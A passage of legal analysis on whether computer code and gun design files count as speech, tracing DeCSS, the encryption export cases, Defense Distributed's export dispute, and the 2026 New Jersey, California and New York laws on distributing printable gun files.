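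The Second Circuit rejected the defendants' argument that a ban on linking required an intent to cause harm, so the studios did not have to prove that Corley wanted anyone to pirate a film. Kaplan had required proof that the person responsible for a link knew the program was on the linked site, knew it was unlawful to offer, and linked in order to spread it. By contrast, liability in *Rice* and for the bomb-making lessons depended on whether the publisher or teacher meant to help a criminal or knew of a criminal's plan.

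Kaplan justified the difference by how programs spread. To sell good copies of a book, a pirate once needed a printing press, which the copyright owner could usually trace. Everyone who received DeCSS could unlock films and also pass on perfect copies of the program, so Kaplan thought it safe to assume that people would use it once it was released. Newman quoted this passage at length. Without this argument, the ban would be harder to defend, because the harm still depended on what other people chose to do with the program.

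### Code for computers, users and programmers

Newman also had to explain a decision his own court had made a year earlier. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000), the defendants sold a program called Recurrence, which took in currency prices and issued buy and sell signals. They told customers to follow its signals "with no second-guessing". The commission charged them with failing to register as trading advisers, and they replied that the registration requirement was a prior restraint.

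The court held that the program, as its sellers had marketed it, did not produce protected speech. The signals were in words, but the customer was supposed to obey them without thinking. Some customers would no doubt treat the signals as advice, and for them the signals might well have been speech. The government could still require registration because of the use the sellers intended.

Newman took two audiences for a programmer's code from *Vartuli*, the computer and the lay user, and added a third, other programmers. The First Amendment never protects code addressed to a computer, because triggering a circuit is not speech. For code addressed to a lay user, protection depends on whether the program gives the user something to consider or just a command to follow. Other programmers can learn from code much as musicians learn from notes, and Newman treated both source and object code as speech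 when addressed to them. The *Vartuli* court had no reason to consider this audience, since nobody had sold Recurrence as something to study.

One file can serve all three audiences. A programmer could study DeCSS to see how the studios' encryption had failed, a film fan could run it by clicking its icon, and a computer would follow the same instructions to unlock the disc. Distinguishing these audiences helps identify which use a law targets, but it doesn't separate lawful files from unlawful ones. The order against Corley targeted what the program did on a computer, but it also stopped him from giving the source code to programmers who only wanted to read it.

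In a footnote, the Second Circuit mentioned programs that could turn an English description into source code. They were still rudimentary in 2001, but Newman expected computers to become increasingly able to carry out instructions written for people. He took this as another reason to treat code as speech, since the English description clearly was. A government lawyer could now turn this argument around. Newman distinguished a cooking recipe from a program because a recipe needs a person to carry it out, and an English sentence no longer does if a computer can carry it out after one click.

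### What happened to the rules and to DeCSS

All three courts left code open to regulation. Fletcher objected to a licensing system without limits, Martin left room for national security, and Newman upheld a ban. Newman concluded that code and programs "can merit First Amendment protection", though people tend to omit the "can" when they repeat the slogan. An Arizona federal judge quoted Newman's words as well-established law in a case described in Princeton CITP's *How programmers communicate through code, legally* (2020).

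The government loosened the encryption controls anyway. The January 2000 rules exempted publicly available encryption source code from licensing. Publishers instead had to notify the government by sending it the code or its web address no later than when the code went online. This removed the main problem Fletcher had identified, because officials had no power to refuse a notice. In 2021 the Commerce Department dropped the notice requirement for most published source code but kept it for non-standard cryptography. Bernstein filed an amended complaint in 2002, but a judge dismissed the case the following year because the government was not threatening to act against him.

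DeCSS spread widely despite the studios' victory. Corley's was one of hundreds of sites that posted it in late 1999, and some of the others ignored the studios' letters. Within months people had rewritten it in various forms of source code. Kaplan knew the program was widely available online when he issued his final order in August 2000, but he hoped the decision would deter others. Fifteen months later, the Second Circuit acknowledged that it was still widely available. In a separate California case over trade secrets, *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner*, an appeals court refused an injunction in 2004 because so many people had already posted the information. The hydrogen bomb case had collapsed for much the same reason. In both cases, the courts could control a named publisher but not the copies others already had.

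### Kerr's objection

Orin Kerr, a law professor, criticised the reasoning in *Junger* soon after the decision. He argued that treating code as speech because it conveys ideas about programming would make all code speech, since code always conveys information about itself. He compared code to a padlock, which nobody thinks is speech even though handing one to someone is a good way to show how it works. Defense Distributed's *Unopposed Application for an Extension of Time to File a Petition* (2026) reproduces a Third Circuit opinion on gun files that quotes two more of Kerr's examples. Robbing a bank is an instructive way to teach bank robbery, and kicking people in the shins is an excellent way to convey the idea of a kick in the shins, but there is no constitutional right to do either.

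Newman answered the padlock example in a footnote. A padlock and a program both convey information, but only the program does so in a notation that people can read. If that brings most programs under the First Amendment, he wrote, that follows from what programs are and is no reason to exclude them. This is a good answer for source code, but it is weaker for object code, which few people ever read, and weaker still for the weights of an AI model.

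Martin had already taken a different view in *Junger*, that a program's function should affect how strictly a court reviews a law, not whether the First Amendment applies at all. Suppose a state bans publishing any working malware, including samples that security researchers share to build defences. If the malware's function put it outside the First Amendment, the state would need only a rational reason for the ban. Under Martin's approach, the ban would have to pass intermediate scrutiny, and the researchers could argue that it bans too much, though the state might still win, as the studios did against Corley.

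The Third Circuit moved towards Kerr's position in 2026 by requiring challengers to show that the code at issue has an expressive use. Silva also argues in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* that the older answers are out of date, because software development and First Amendment analysis have both changed since courts began comparing code to a foreign language.

Martin's approach works smoothly only if laws against harmful programs count as content-neutral. Corley's lawyers argued that the ban on DeCSS singled out writing on one subject, how to get around CSS. Newman disagreed because the government's purpose had nothing to do with what readers might learn. But a programmer can learn how to unlock the disc from the same instructions that unlock it, and the Supreme Court has since held in *Reed* that an innocent purpose does not save a law that is content-based on its face. If a court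 accepted Corley's argument, such a ban would face strict scrutiny and would probably be struck down. Judges who wanted to avoid that result would have a strong reason to adopt Kerr's view and hold that the program was never speech.

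## Printable gun files under US export rules, 2013 to 2021

The encryption rules of the 1990s treated posting a program online as exporting it. In 2013 the State Department applied the same idea to files for making guns. The dispute reached two appeals courts, but neither decided whether the files were protected speech. It also moved from one government department to another, and led to a new rule that restricts posting gun files that are ready for a machine to use.

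### The Liberator

Cody Wilson, the founder of the Texas non-profit Defense Distributed, designed a single-shot plastic pistol called the Liberator. Blackman, who was one of the group's lawyers, writes in *The Right to Code and Share Arms* (2020) that the pistol had twelve plastic parts and a metal firing pin. Wilson posted the design files on 5 May 2013. More than 100,000 people downloaded them in the few days before he took them down.

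Wilson took down his printable gun files because the State Department wrote to him on 8 May 2013. The Arms Export Control Act of 1976 lets the President control exports of anything on the US Munitions List, which then included ordinary pistols and rifles. The list also covered "technical data" for making them, such as blueprints and instructions. The department's regulations defined exporting to include disclosing technical data to a foreigner, even one inside the United States. Since foreigners can download files from an open website, officials argued that Wilson needed approval before he posted them. Exporting without approval was punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

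Wilson asked the department which of his files it controlled. The regulations set a 45-day target for an answer, but officials took nearly two years and cleared only some of the files. Copies of all the files stayed on file-sharing sites such as The Pirate Bay.

In almost forty years of these controls, the State Department had never publicly acted against anyone for posting unclassified files they had made themselves. Justice Department lawyers had warned since 1978 that using the rules to stop such publication would violate the First Amendment.

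### The Fifth Circuit and Judge Jones

Defense Distributed sued in May 2015 and asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have let it post files while the case went on. By then it also sold the Ghost Gunner, a desktop milling machine that could turn an unfinished piece of metal into the lower receiver of an AR-15 rifle. The lower receiver, to which the other parts attach, is the only part that counts as a firearm under federal law. It normally carries a serial number, while buyers can usually get the other parts anonymously, so someone who mills a receiver at home can build an untraceable rifle. The State Department restricted exports of the files for milling a receiver with the Ghost Gunner, but not exports of the machine or its manual.

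The trial judge refused the injunction, and the Fifth Circuit upheld that refusal two to one in *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (2016). Judge Eugene Davis reasoned that if the court wrongly refused the injunction, the group would lose its freedom to publish for a time, but if it wrongly granted one, foreign websites would copy the new files and keep them "essentially forever". Warren had used much the same reasoning to stop the hydrogen bomb article. Davis took no position on whether the files were speech, whether posting them was an export or whether the approval rule was a prior restraint.

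This argument is too broad on its own, because it applies to almost anything people post online, which others can always copy. It therefore has to depend on how bad the permanent harm would be. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that supported Defense Distributed in court, pointed out that a plastic one-shot pistol is far less dangerous than the trigger of a hydrogen bomb. Davis answered that the ability to make untraceable guns anywhere "with virtually no technical skill" did not yet exist.

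Judge Edith Jones dissented, writing that to export something is to send it to another country and that Congress had not authorised the department to control free publication at home. She also thought the rule was content-based under *Reed*, because it applied to files about guns but not to files about jewellery or kitchen supplies. She would have applied strict scrutiny and struck the rule down, since it also burdened journalists and hobby gunsmiths who had no wish to help a foreign enemy. Like Fletcher in *Bernstein*, she objected to a licensing system with vague criteria, weak deadlines and no court review.

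The department argued that the files were functional because they let someone make a gun "at the push of a button". Jones replied that a CAD file, a design model of an object, doesn't direct a computer to do anything. The recipient must supply software to turn the model into printer movements, as well as the printer, the plastic and the know-how to assemble the parts. In her view, CAD files differed from blueprints "only in degree". Her description fits the Liberator files well but the Ghost Gunner files less well, because those let the machine carry out most of the manufacturing.

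The full court voted nine to five against rehearing the case, and the Supreme Court declined to take it in January 2018.

### The settlement and the move to Commerce

In June 2018 the State Department settled, although it had won at every stage. It agreed to let Defense Distributed publish the files and to propose removing them from the Munitions List. Blackman quotes the State Department's explanation that the Justice Department expected to lose on First Amendment grounds.

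Before the group's planned release on 1 August, nearly two dozen states and several gun-control groups went to court. Blackman argued four emergency motions in five days and won the first three. In the fourth, a federal judge in Washington State blocked the settlement nationwide. By then people had downloaded the files thousands more times.

The government then tried to move the files from State Department to Commerce Department control by regulation. In January 2020 the State Department removed most non-automatic and semi-automatic guns, and the files for making them, from the Munitions List. Commerce's original proposal would have let people post gun files freely, because its export rules generally exclude published material. After many people objected, Commerce's final rule kept control of certain gun files even when they were published.

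Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia sued the same day, including New Jersey, which already had its own statute against distributing gun files. The states argued, among other things, that the public had had no chance to comment on the new exception. The Washington State Office of the Attorney General warned that loopholes would leave Commerce unable to regulate printed guns "in any meaningful way". In March 2020 a trial judge blocked the transfer of the files to Commerce, so they stayed under State Department control.

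In *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2021), the Ninth Circuit lifted that order by two votes to one. Congress had barred courts from reviewing the "designation" of items for the Munitions List, and Judge Ryan Nelson read "designation" to include removal. A separate statute exempted Commerce's export decisions from the general law for challenging federal regulations. Judge Robert Whaley, dissenting, thought Congress had shielded only decisions to add items. He also criticised the State Department for keeping the settlement secret until the public comment period had closed. The government received about 3,000 comments during that period, and more than 106,000 emails about gun files after the settlement became public.

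The transfer took effect on 26 May 2021. The ruling did not address free speech, because the states had complained that the government controlled the files too little.

### Published files and the exception for guns

The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations generally do not cover unclassified technology or software once it is available to the public without limits on passing it on (eCFR, *§ 734.7 Published*). It can be made available through a library, an open conference or a public website. The State Department had treated posting as an export that needed approval, but under Commerce's rules posting usually ends the control. This is also why the exclusion matters for open-weight AI models.

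Paragraph (c) creates the exception for guns, which covers software or technology for producing a complete firearm, or its frame or receiver. A file for a magazine or a barrel alone falls outside it. Someone must have made the file available by posting it on the internet. The file must also be in an electronic format, "such as AMF or G-code" (G-code is a list of movements and settings for a machine), and be "ready for insertion" into a computer-controlled machine tool, a 3D printer or other equipment that uses it to make the item. Such machine-ready files are called computer-aided manufacturing (CAM) files.

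Anyone who wants to post a covered file needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that runs export controls. According to the bureau's *FAQs for the Commerce Categories I-III (final rule)* (2021), applications face a "policy of denial", so the licence requirement is close to a ban. A violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. The bureau requires a separate licence from each person who reposts a file, however many copies are already online. By contrast, the government stopped trying to block the hydrogen bomb article once the design was public.

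The Bureau of Industry and Security defended the exception in *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2020), the notice that announced the final rule. It argued that the covered files are functional because they can cause a machine to make a gun, and that limiting their spread therefore does not violate the First Amendment. Newman had upheld the ban on DeCSS on similar grounds. Under the rule, people may still publish books about making guns, and Americans may give or post CAM files to one another within the country.

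### One receiver in three forms

Suppose Carla, an American engineer, has designed a new lower receiver and has not yet shown it to anyone. She has a drawing with measurements, a CAD file and a G-code file for a particular machine.

She can post the drawing without a licence because it is not ready for insertion into any equipment. A reader would first have to build a computer model from it or machine the part by hand. She needs a licence to post the G-code because the matching machine can run it as it is.

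The CAD file is harder to classify. Before anyone can print it, a program called a slicer must divide the model into thin layers and work out the printer's movements. Blackman argues that the user still has real work to do, because the print may fail without the right settings. But the bureau's guidance extends the exception to any CAD file that software can convert into a machine-ready file with "no or minimal" further input. The file is probably covered if the slicer's standard settings produce a working receiver, but probably not if the user first has to repair the model or make difficult choices about how to produce it.

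Emailing a design abroad is also an export, so if Carla emails any of these unpublished files to a factory in Germany instead of posting them online, the ordinary licence requirement applies.

| Form of the design | What the recipient must add | Posting on an open website | Emailing to a German factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing | A computer model or hand machining | No licence needed | Licence needed |
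| CAD file | Conversion software and perhaps some settings | Depends on how much work conversion takes | Licence needed |
| G-code file | The matching machine and material | Licence needed, normally refused | Licence needed |

Carla can therefore show her drawing publicly without a licence but needs one to send it privately to a German engineer. The bomb-making statute similarly put Anna, who sent a private message, at more risk than Ben, who posted in public. But Anna's risk came from what she knew about her friend's plans, while Carla's intentions have no bearing on whether she needs a licence.

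### Readiness for a machine as a legal line

The main advantage of a readiness test is that it depends on the file rather than the poster's state of mind. An official can load a G-code file into a machine and see whether it runs. The test also allows discussion, journalism and teaching. It reflects a difference in danger, since a drawing is of little use to someone who cannot machine metal.

The main weakness of a rule limited to files that a machine can run directly is that design models are easy to convert into such files. Slicers are free and widely available, and a home user can often convert a model in a few minutes. The rule would also miss the form in which people usually share printable objects. They have good reason to share design models instead of G-code, because G-code made for one printer may not work on another. Even AMF, one of the two formats named in the regulation, describes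 an object's shape and normally has to go through a slicer before printing.

The bureau's broader reading deals with this problem but makes it less clear which files the exception covers. How much input counts as "minimal" depends on the user's skill and software. As slicers improve, a CAD file that once needed careful preparation may need only a single click, and the exception could then cover the file even though nobody has changed it. Carla can ask the bureau for a ruling on her file, but she would then have to consult the government before publishing, much as Bernstein did.

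Someone might try to avoid the exception by posting an incomplete file and supplying the rest later. The bureau says the regulations separately forbid acting with intent to evade them. Prosecutors would then have to prove that intent, which the readiness test does not require.

The test would be even less useful for prompts, because any prompt, whether for a birthday card or for malware, can be pasted straight into a model without conversion. A law against dangerous prompts would therefore have to define them by what they produce. This is harder to do for a prompt than for a gun file, because the file contains the shape of the receiver regardless of which printer makes it.

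## State bans on distributing gun files in New Jersey and California

The federal export rule leaves Americans free to share gun files within the country, but in 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to send a printable gun design to almost anyone in the state. In February 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, rejected a challenge to that law and ruled that the First Amendment does not automatically apply to computer code. California, which has a similar ban, sued the people behind two gun-file websites that same month.

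### New Jersey's 2018 statute

New Jersey first tried to use existing laws. In July 2018, when Defense Distributed was about to republish its files under the federal settlement, the state's attorney general told the group to stop publishing them for New Jersey residents and threatened to sue under nuisance and negligence law. According to Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), he also urged the group's internet providers to drop it. The group took the files down and for some months mailed them to customers on USB drives and memory cards.

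In November 2018 the New Jersey legislature made it a crime to distribute certain files to anyone in the state who is not registered or licensed there as a gun manufacturer. The law covers CAD files and other code or instructions stored and displayed as a digital model, if they "may be used to program a three-dimensional printer" to make a gun, receiver, magazine or component. Distributing includes selling, lending, publishing, displaying, advertising and offering, whether or not for money, and attempts also count. This is a second-degree crime, which normally means five to ten years in prison. A companion offence applies to unlicensed people who print the gun.

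Suppose Carla, the engineer with the new receiver, has a friend in Newark who collects guns but has no manufacturer's licence. Emailing him the CAD file would be a crime under New Jersey law. Emailing a scan of her drawing probably would not, because a printer cannot work from a picture. The G-code is harder to classify, since a list of machine movements is not obviously a "digital model", but a court would be reluctant to exempt the version that needs the least work to produce the part.

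The wording of the offence does not mention why Carla sent the file or what her friend plans to do with it. Posting the file publicly would not protect her the way it protected Ben under the bomb-making statute, because making it available over the internet counts as distributing it. To comply, a publisher has to keep the files from unlicensed New Jersey residents. Defense Distributed has done so since 2020 by screening visitors before it sends them anything. The threat of prosecution changed the behaviour of a publisher the state could identify, but Defense Distributed says people had already downloaded its files millions of times.

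### The vagueness challenge

Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights organisation whose members wanted the files, challenged the New Jersey law. They spent years disputing whether the case belonged in Texas or New Jersey. A New Jersey federal judge dismissed the case in 2023, and on 12 February 2026 three Third Circuit judges upheld the dismissal in an opinion written by Judge Cheryl Krause. Defense Distributed later attached the opinion to a filing in the Supreme Court.

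The group argued, among other things, that the phrase "may be used" made the law too vague. A criminal law is void if it does not give an ordinary person fair notice of what it forbids. The group pointed out that a file one programmer can use may be useless to another, so a publisher cannot know in advance which files are illegal.

Krause replied that the test is whether the file can program a printer to make a gun part, regardless of the recipient's skill and "irrespective of any other uses it may have". This may sometimes be hard to establish, but a law is not vague just because a fact is hard to prove, and the requirement of proof beyond reasonable doubt protects defendants in close cases. She also noted that the law does not cover most kinds of code and file.

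This reading avoids a problem with the federal export rule, under which a CAD file's status depends on how much work it takes to convert, but it makes the New Jersey law broad. A model of a spring that fits both a pistol and a power drill can be used to print a gun component, so on Krause's reading the law may cover it whatever the designer intended. The judges did not decide whether the law forbids too much protected speech, because the plaintiffs had not shown that it restricted speech at all.

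### Coverage and the musical score

Krause treated whether the First Amendment covers code at all as a separate question, to be settled before whether it protects that code. She agreed with the older rulings on encryption and DVD software that the First Amendment can cover code. But she noted that code also performs tasks, often with hardly any human involvement, and she compared writing purely functional code to building a car engine. She therefore held that the First Amendment does not cover code with no expressive purpose, use or intent, and that anyone challenging a law must show that the particular use of code it restricts communicates ideas.

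This conflicted with *Junger*, which compared source code to a musical score. Krause accepted that the comparison was appealing but rejected it as a reason to cover all code. Playing and composing music are always expressive, she wrote, so a score has no purely functional use. Code, however, can cause something entirely inexpressive to happen.

That is a good answer to the claim that all code is speech, but it doesn't fully answer *Junger*, which left the program's function to be weighed at a later stage. The judges' main disagreement is over who bears the burden of proof. Krause cited *Clark v. Community for Creative Non-Violence* (1984), in which protesters wanted to sleep in parks near the White House to draw attention to homelessness. The Supreme Court noted there that people who claim their conduct is expressive must show that the First Amendment applies to it. Nobody has to show this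 for a pamphlet, so Krause's rule depends on treating a code file as more like sleeping in a park than like a pamphlet, at least until the file's publisher shows otherwise.

Defense Distributed also argued that its files were information, and that the Supreme Court had described creating and spreading information as speech. Krause thought the Court had not needed that remark to decide the case. She paid more attention to *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), which involved an illegally recorded phone call between two union negotiators. The Court treated handing over the recording as speech, much like handing over a pamphlet, because the purpose was to let the recipient know what the negotiators had said. Krause took this to show that whether sharing information counts as speech depends partly on why it is shared.

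### Navigational charts and the five factors

Krause found a closer comparison in navigational charts. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people sued the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia after relying on it and becoming so ill that they needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit ruled for the publisher and distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products. It called a chart a technical tool, like a compass, and called the book "pure thought and expression". Krause also quoted the law professor Robert Post, who argues that the First Amendment doesn't cover a chart because its readers are meant to depend on it rather than engage with it.

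The chart comparison is useful but limited. *Winter* was about a book, so its remarks on charts were not part of the holding, and it was a product-liability case, not a challenge to a law that banned publication. Reliance also doesn't clearly separate books from charts, since the mushroom hunters relied on their book as completely as any pilot relies on a chart. A gun design does resemble a chart in that most people who print it will follow its dimensions without considering whether they agree with them.

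From these cases Krause drew a list of five factors for judges to consider:

- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code
- how people use it in context
- who is communicating through it, and with whom or what
- what the code is for, which may be to perform a function, to express an idea or both
- what it communicates, if anything

She did not rank the factors or say how many a publisher must satisfy. Most of them concern how people use a file, so the same file could be protected in one setting and not in another. If a lecturer sends the Liberator model to engineering students to show how its designer kept a plastic barrel from bursting, the First Amendment probably covers that, because the lecturer is explaining an idea to people who can understand it. A website that offers the model to anyone, with printer settings and a shopping list, has a weaker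 claim. New Jersey's law does not distinguish between the two, so if any of the students is in New Jersey and has no manufacturer's licence, the lecturer commits the same offence as the website.

### What the court decided

The court upheld the dismissal because the complaint contained too little information about the gun files. It did not hold that such files are unprotected. The complaint listed file formats and referred to "files concerning" the Liberator, which might have contained anything from a printable model to a history of the pistol. It did not identify which files the statute banned, and the statute plainly does not ban some of them, such as text files about federal gun laws. Its only claim about expression was that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value "in the abstract". Krause rejected this as a conclusion without supporting facts.

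The judges said they had no occasion to consider the specific properties of CAD and CAM files, but acknowledged that these formats may not fit the distinction between source code and object code. They also did not decide whether the New Jersey law is content-based, whether it is a prior restraint, or whether it would survive either form of scrutiny. A publisher with a more detailed complaint could raise these questions again.

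Defense Distributed itself cannot refile, because the dismissal was final. The trial judge had offered to let the plaintiffs add the missing details, and they refused. Cody Wilson, Defense Distributed's founder, told Courthouse News that the group had described what the files did and that the court had purposely evaded the question. The Second Amendment Foundation, in *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026), blamed "legal technicalities and perceived factual deficiencies". The factual deficiencies were real, but the plaintiffs could easily have avoided them. They probably wanted a ruling that code is speech without further proof, and they risked the case to get it. In April, the Third Circuit refused to rehear the case.

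### The petition to the Supreme Court

In August 2026 the plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that the Third Circuit considered function at the wrong stage. They say a court should follow *Junger* and consider what code does only when deciding how much the government may regulate it. The Third Circuit instead used function as a reason to demand extra proof before the First Amendment applied. The plaintiffs add that their files do not run by themselves and are "mere information stores".

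The petitioners' view would require New Jersey to justify its ban from the start, whereas Krause's would require this only once the publisher has explained what its files express. Explaining the files is a modest burden for a group with lawyers, but a hobbyist with two hundred of them might find it easier to take them down.

The conflict between the courts is less clear than the petition suggests. The question it presents is whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code", but the Third Circuit objected that nobody had shown these files to be communicative. *Junger* concerned source code, and a gun model is not source code. The petition also cites *Green v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2022), in which the appeals court in Washington, D.C. said that all the circuits to address the issue agreed that code is speech, but the government had conceded that point. Even so, a trial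 judge in Ohio who follows *Junger* and one in New Jersey who follows Krause would now start from opposite presumptions about a source-code file.

New Jersey at first waived its right to respond, but on 24 September the Court asked for a response, which usually means that at least one justice wants to look at the case more closely. New Jersey filed its brief opposing review on 25 November. The U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), No. 26-184, listed no later step as of 2 December 2026.

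The Court could also take the case without ruling on code. The petition's other question is whether the New Jersey court had to send the case back to Texas after the Fifth Circuit ruled that the case should never have left. If the plaintiffs won on that point alone, they would get a new hearing in a circuit that Krause's ruling does not bind.

### California's AB 1263 and the suit against Gatalog

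California enforces its ban through civil lawsuits, which since 2023 can be brought against anyone who knowingly distributes "digital firearm manufacturing code" to a person in the state, with exceptions for federally licensed manufacturers, the police and on-duty members of the armed forces. The definition includes both CAD and CAM files by name, so Carla's G-code would clearly count.

Assembly Bill 1263, in force since 1 January 2026, added a broader ban on "knowingly, willfully, or recklessly" causing, aiding, promoting or facilitating the unlawful manufacture of guns. It also created a rebuttable presumption against people who own or manage a website that distributes the code. Penalties reach $25,000 for each violation of either rule.

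The word "recklessly" makes this duty much wider than the bomb-making statute, which requires intent or knowledge. A reckless person is aware of a serious risk and ignores it. California bans printing a gun without a manufacturer's licence, so almost any Californian who prints one of these designs at home is breaking the law. A publisher who knows that Californians download the designs can hardly deny the risk. The rule is therefore vulnerable to the Fourth Circuit's warning in *Rice*, the *Hit Man* case, against holding publishers liable merely because they foresee misuse, particularly when the state applies the rule to written guides.

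The new duty also extends beyond files. If someone circulated a prompt that makes an AI model design a printable receiver, New Jersey's ban on distributing files probably would not apply, because the prompt is not a digital model. California could argue that the sender had recklessly facilitated illegal manufacture, although no court has tested that reading.

On 6 February 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and the San Francisco city attorney, David Chiu, sued the Gatalog Foundation, CTRLPew LLC and three men who run or design for them. The Gatalog website links to pages on the file-sharing platform Odysee, where anyone can download the designs for free. The CTRLPew website links to the same files and adds tutorials. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* counts more than 150 designs, including over 130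 guns. The others are accessories that California bans, such as silencers and small devices called auto-sears that make a semi-automatic gun fire continuously.

Investigators tested one design, a frame for a Glock-style pistol. The complaint alleges that the person who killed Brian Thompson, the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, in 2024 used a version of the same design. An analyst downloaded the files on a computer in California, and the state printed three frames with the recommended printer, plastic and settings. Each frame took about seven and a half hours to print. A firearms agent then spent an hour assembling a pistol from one frame and parts anyone can buy, and the pistol worked. According to the complaint, a suitable printer costs about $200 and a spool of plastic costs $20 to $30.

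The test is good evidence that the files work and that printing them takes little effort. It shows less about what a beginner could do, because a specialist assembled the gun and the total of eight and a half hours excludes the time spent buying parts. But it weakens the argument that a CAD file leaves the real work to the user. A text file supplied with the design lists the printer settings and describes the models as already "oriented and scaled properly". The recipient still has to run a slicer, but someone else has already made most of the decisions.

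The rise in California's recoveries of ghost guns, meaning homemade guns without serial numbers, does not measure the harm done by gun files, because not all of these guns are printed. According to the complaint, California police forces reported recovering 26 in 2015 and an average of more than 11,000 a year from 2021 to 2025, though the figures for 2024 and 2025 also include auto-sears. People have traditionally built ghost guns from kits or unfinished metal and plastic frames, and the complaint gives no statewide figure for printed ones. San Francisco police recovered hundreds of ghost guns from 2022 to 2025, of which about 40 had printed parts. Printed guns may well be a growing share, as the state says, especially since regulators have tightened the rules on kits.

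### The Florida countersuit

Bloomberg Government's *Bonta ‘Ghost Gun’ Blueprint Suit Draws First Amendment Challenge* (2026) reported that CTRLPew asked a federal court in Florida to protect it five days after California sued. The Third Circuit issued its ruling the day after CTRLPew's request. On 27 February the Florida judge in *CTRLPew LLC v. Chiu* denied temporary relief. According to Defense Distributed, the judge called Krause's approach "persuasive", adopted her five factors and found too few facts in the complaint to apply them. Florida is outside the Third Circuit, so the ruling did not bind the judge.

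The company's lawyers then supplied the facts in CTRLPEW's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 May. The complaint calls the gun models "digital sculptures" and says that most users open them on a screen, rotate them, look for hidden jokes and discuss them. It also says that the models contain no machine instructions, and that anyone who wants to print one must choose a machine, material, temperature, supports and much else.

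Its main example is the "Joshie Woshie 9", a pistol frame that Alexander Holladay designed to mock Pennsylvania governor Josh Shapiro for opposing homemade guns. Holladay covered it with hearts, a cartoon portrait of Shapiro and the words "Cereal Number 1", a pun on the serial numbers that ghost guns lack.

This model plainly expresses something, so it would probably pass Krause's test, but that may not help the company much. California could apply Judge Newman's reasoning about skeleton keys with slogans on them and say that it objects to the working pistol frame, not the joke, and that Holladay may publish the portrait on anything that can't be used as a frame. The decoration also doesn't help defend the plain frames that make up most of the collection. If judges did accept the decoration as a reason to protect the file, designers could bring any gun file under the First Amendment by adding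 a caricature.

### Publishers in another state

The two companies are based in Orlando, and the three men work with them there or online. California therefore has to show that its courts have power over people who put files on a website open to the whole world. Under US law, the defendants must have directed their activity at California, and it is generally not enough that someone in the state could download the files.

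The state's best evidence is the CAG19, a design whose instructions say the project aims to give Californians "the entire legal process" for printing and assembling a rifle that complies with state law. In its complaint, the state also alleges that CTRLPew sells stickers mocking California's gun laws, takes donations from Californians and, in its terms of service, gives California users a state agency to contact with complaints. The CAG19 is strong evidence for that one design, but the stickers and the terms of service show little more than that the company is aware of California. CTRLPew replies that it does not aim its publications at any particular state.

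In the Florida case, CTRLPew wants an order that California may not penalise publishing, reading or gun repair in Florida. It does not ask the judge to stop the California lawsuit or to limit what California does within its own borders. The difficulty is that posting a file in Florida also has effects in California. CTRLPew says it would have to block Californians from files it posted years before AB 1263 took effect. Defense Distributed's screening of New Jersey visitors shows that a publisher can do this, though a visitor can disguise their location and a friend in another state can pass the file on.

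Holladay has stopped publishing new designs. Jonathan Adams, one of the Florida plaintiffs, owns a legal printed gun whose grip has broken three times. Holladay has designed a reinforced version but is afraid to release it, so Adams cannot get it. California's law thus already affects what people can read and make in a state that has not adopted it.

California has asked its own court for a preliminary injunction. It has said it might have to enforce such an order through internet providers and other companies that support the websites, which would not require the Floridians' cooperation. AmmoLand's *CTRLPEW Expands Federal Lawsuit, Accuses California Of Policing 3D Gun Speech* (2026) reported that the California suit was still pending in May. Neither court has since issued a reported decision on the injunction or the amended complaint.

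States can control physical goods more easily than files, because somebody has to deliver the goods. Giffords' *People of the State of California v. Coast Runner Industries, Inc* describes an April 2025 order that stopped Defense Distributed and related companies from selling a computer-controlled milling machine in California while a lawsuit over it continues. *New California ghost gun lawsuit takes aim at company* (Sharp, 2026) reports that San Diego County sued Polymaker, a maker of printer plastic, in October 2026, alleging that it marketed its plastic to Californians for building illegal guns. Printer plastic has many innocent uses, so the county has to rely on how the company sold it. A court order against a supplier can stop deliveries to California, but it doesn't stop anyone in Florida from publishing a file.

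## Checking designs at the machine: gun-blocking printers and DNA-order screening

In 2026 New York and California passed laws that regulate 3D printers as well as design files. Under both laws, a printer would have to check each design before printing and refuse to make gun parts. The files could still circulate, but recipients would lack one of the other things they need, a machine that will print them. Suppliers of synthetic DNA already screen orders in a similar way, with the advantage that the machine is usually on their own premises.

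### New York's law

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's measures on 27 May 2026 as part of the state budget, according to PoliticsNY's *Hochul signs bills aimed at improving public safety* (2026). New York also regulates the gun files themselves. *N.Y. Penal Law Section 265.10*, as published by Public.Law, makes it a crime to knowingly distribute "digital firearm manufacturing code" to anyone who lacks either a state gunsmith's licence or a federal firearms licence. Possessing the code is also a crime if the person intends to make an illegal gun or to distribute the code to an unlicensed person in the state. The governor's original proposal made these offences felonies, but the legislature reduced them to class A misdemeanours, which carry less than a year in jail.

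The distribution offence has an exception that New Jersey's lacks. Senders are not guilty if they reasonably believe that the recipient will not pass the code on unlawfully or use it to make an illegal gun. Carla, the engineer with the new receiver, could email her CAD file to a historian in Buffalo who wants to study it. She could hardly reasonably believe that of everyone who might download the file from a public website. The exception covers only distribution, so, read literally, the statute allows Carla to send the file but makes it a crime for her to possess it while she intends to send it. A court would probably avoid that result.

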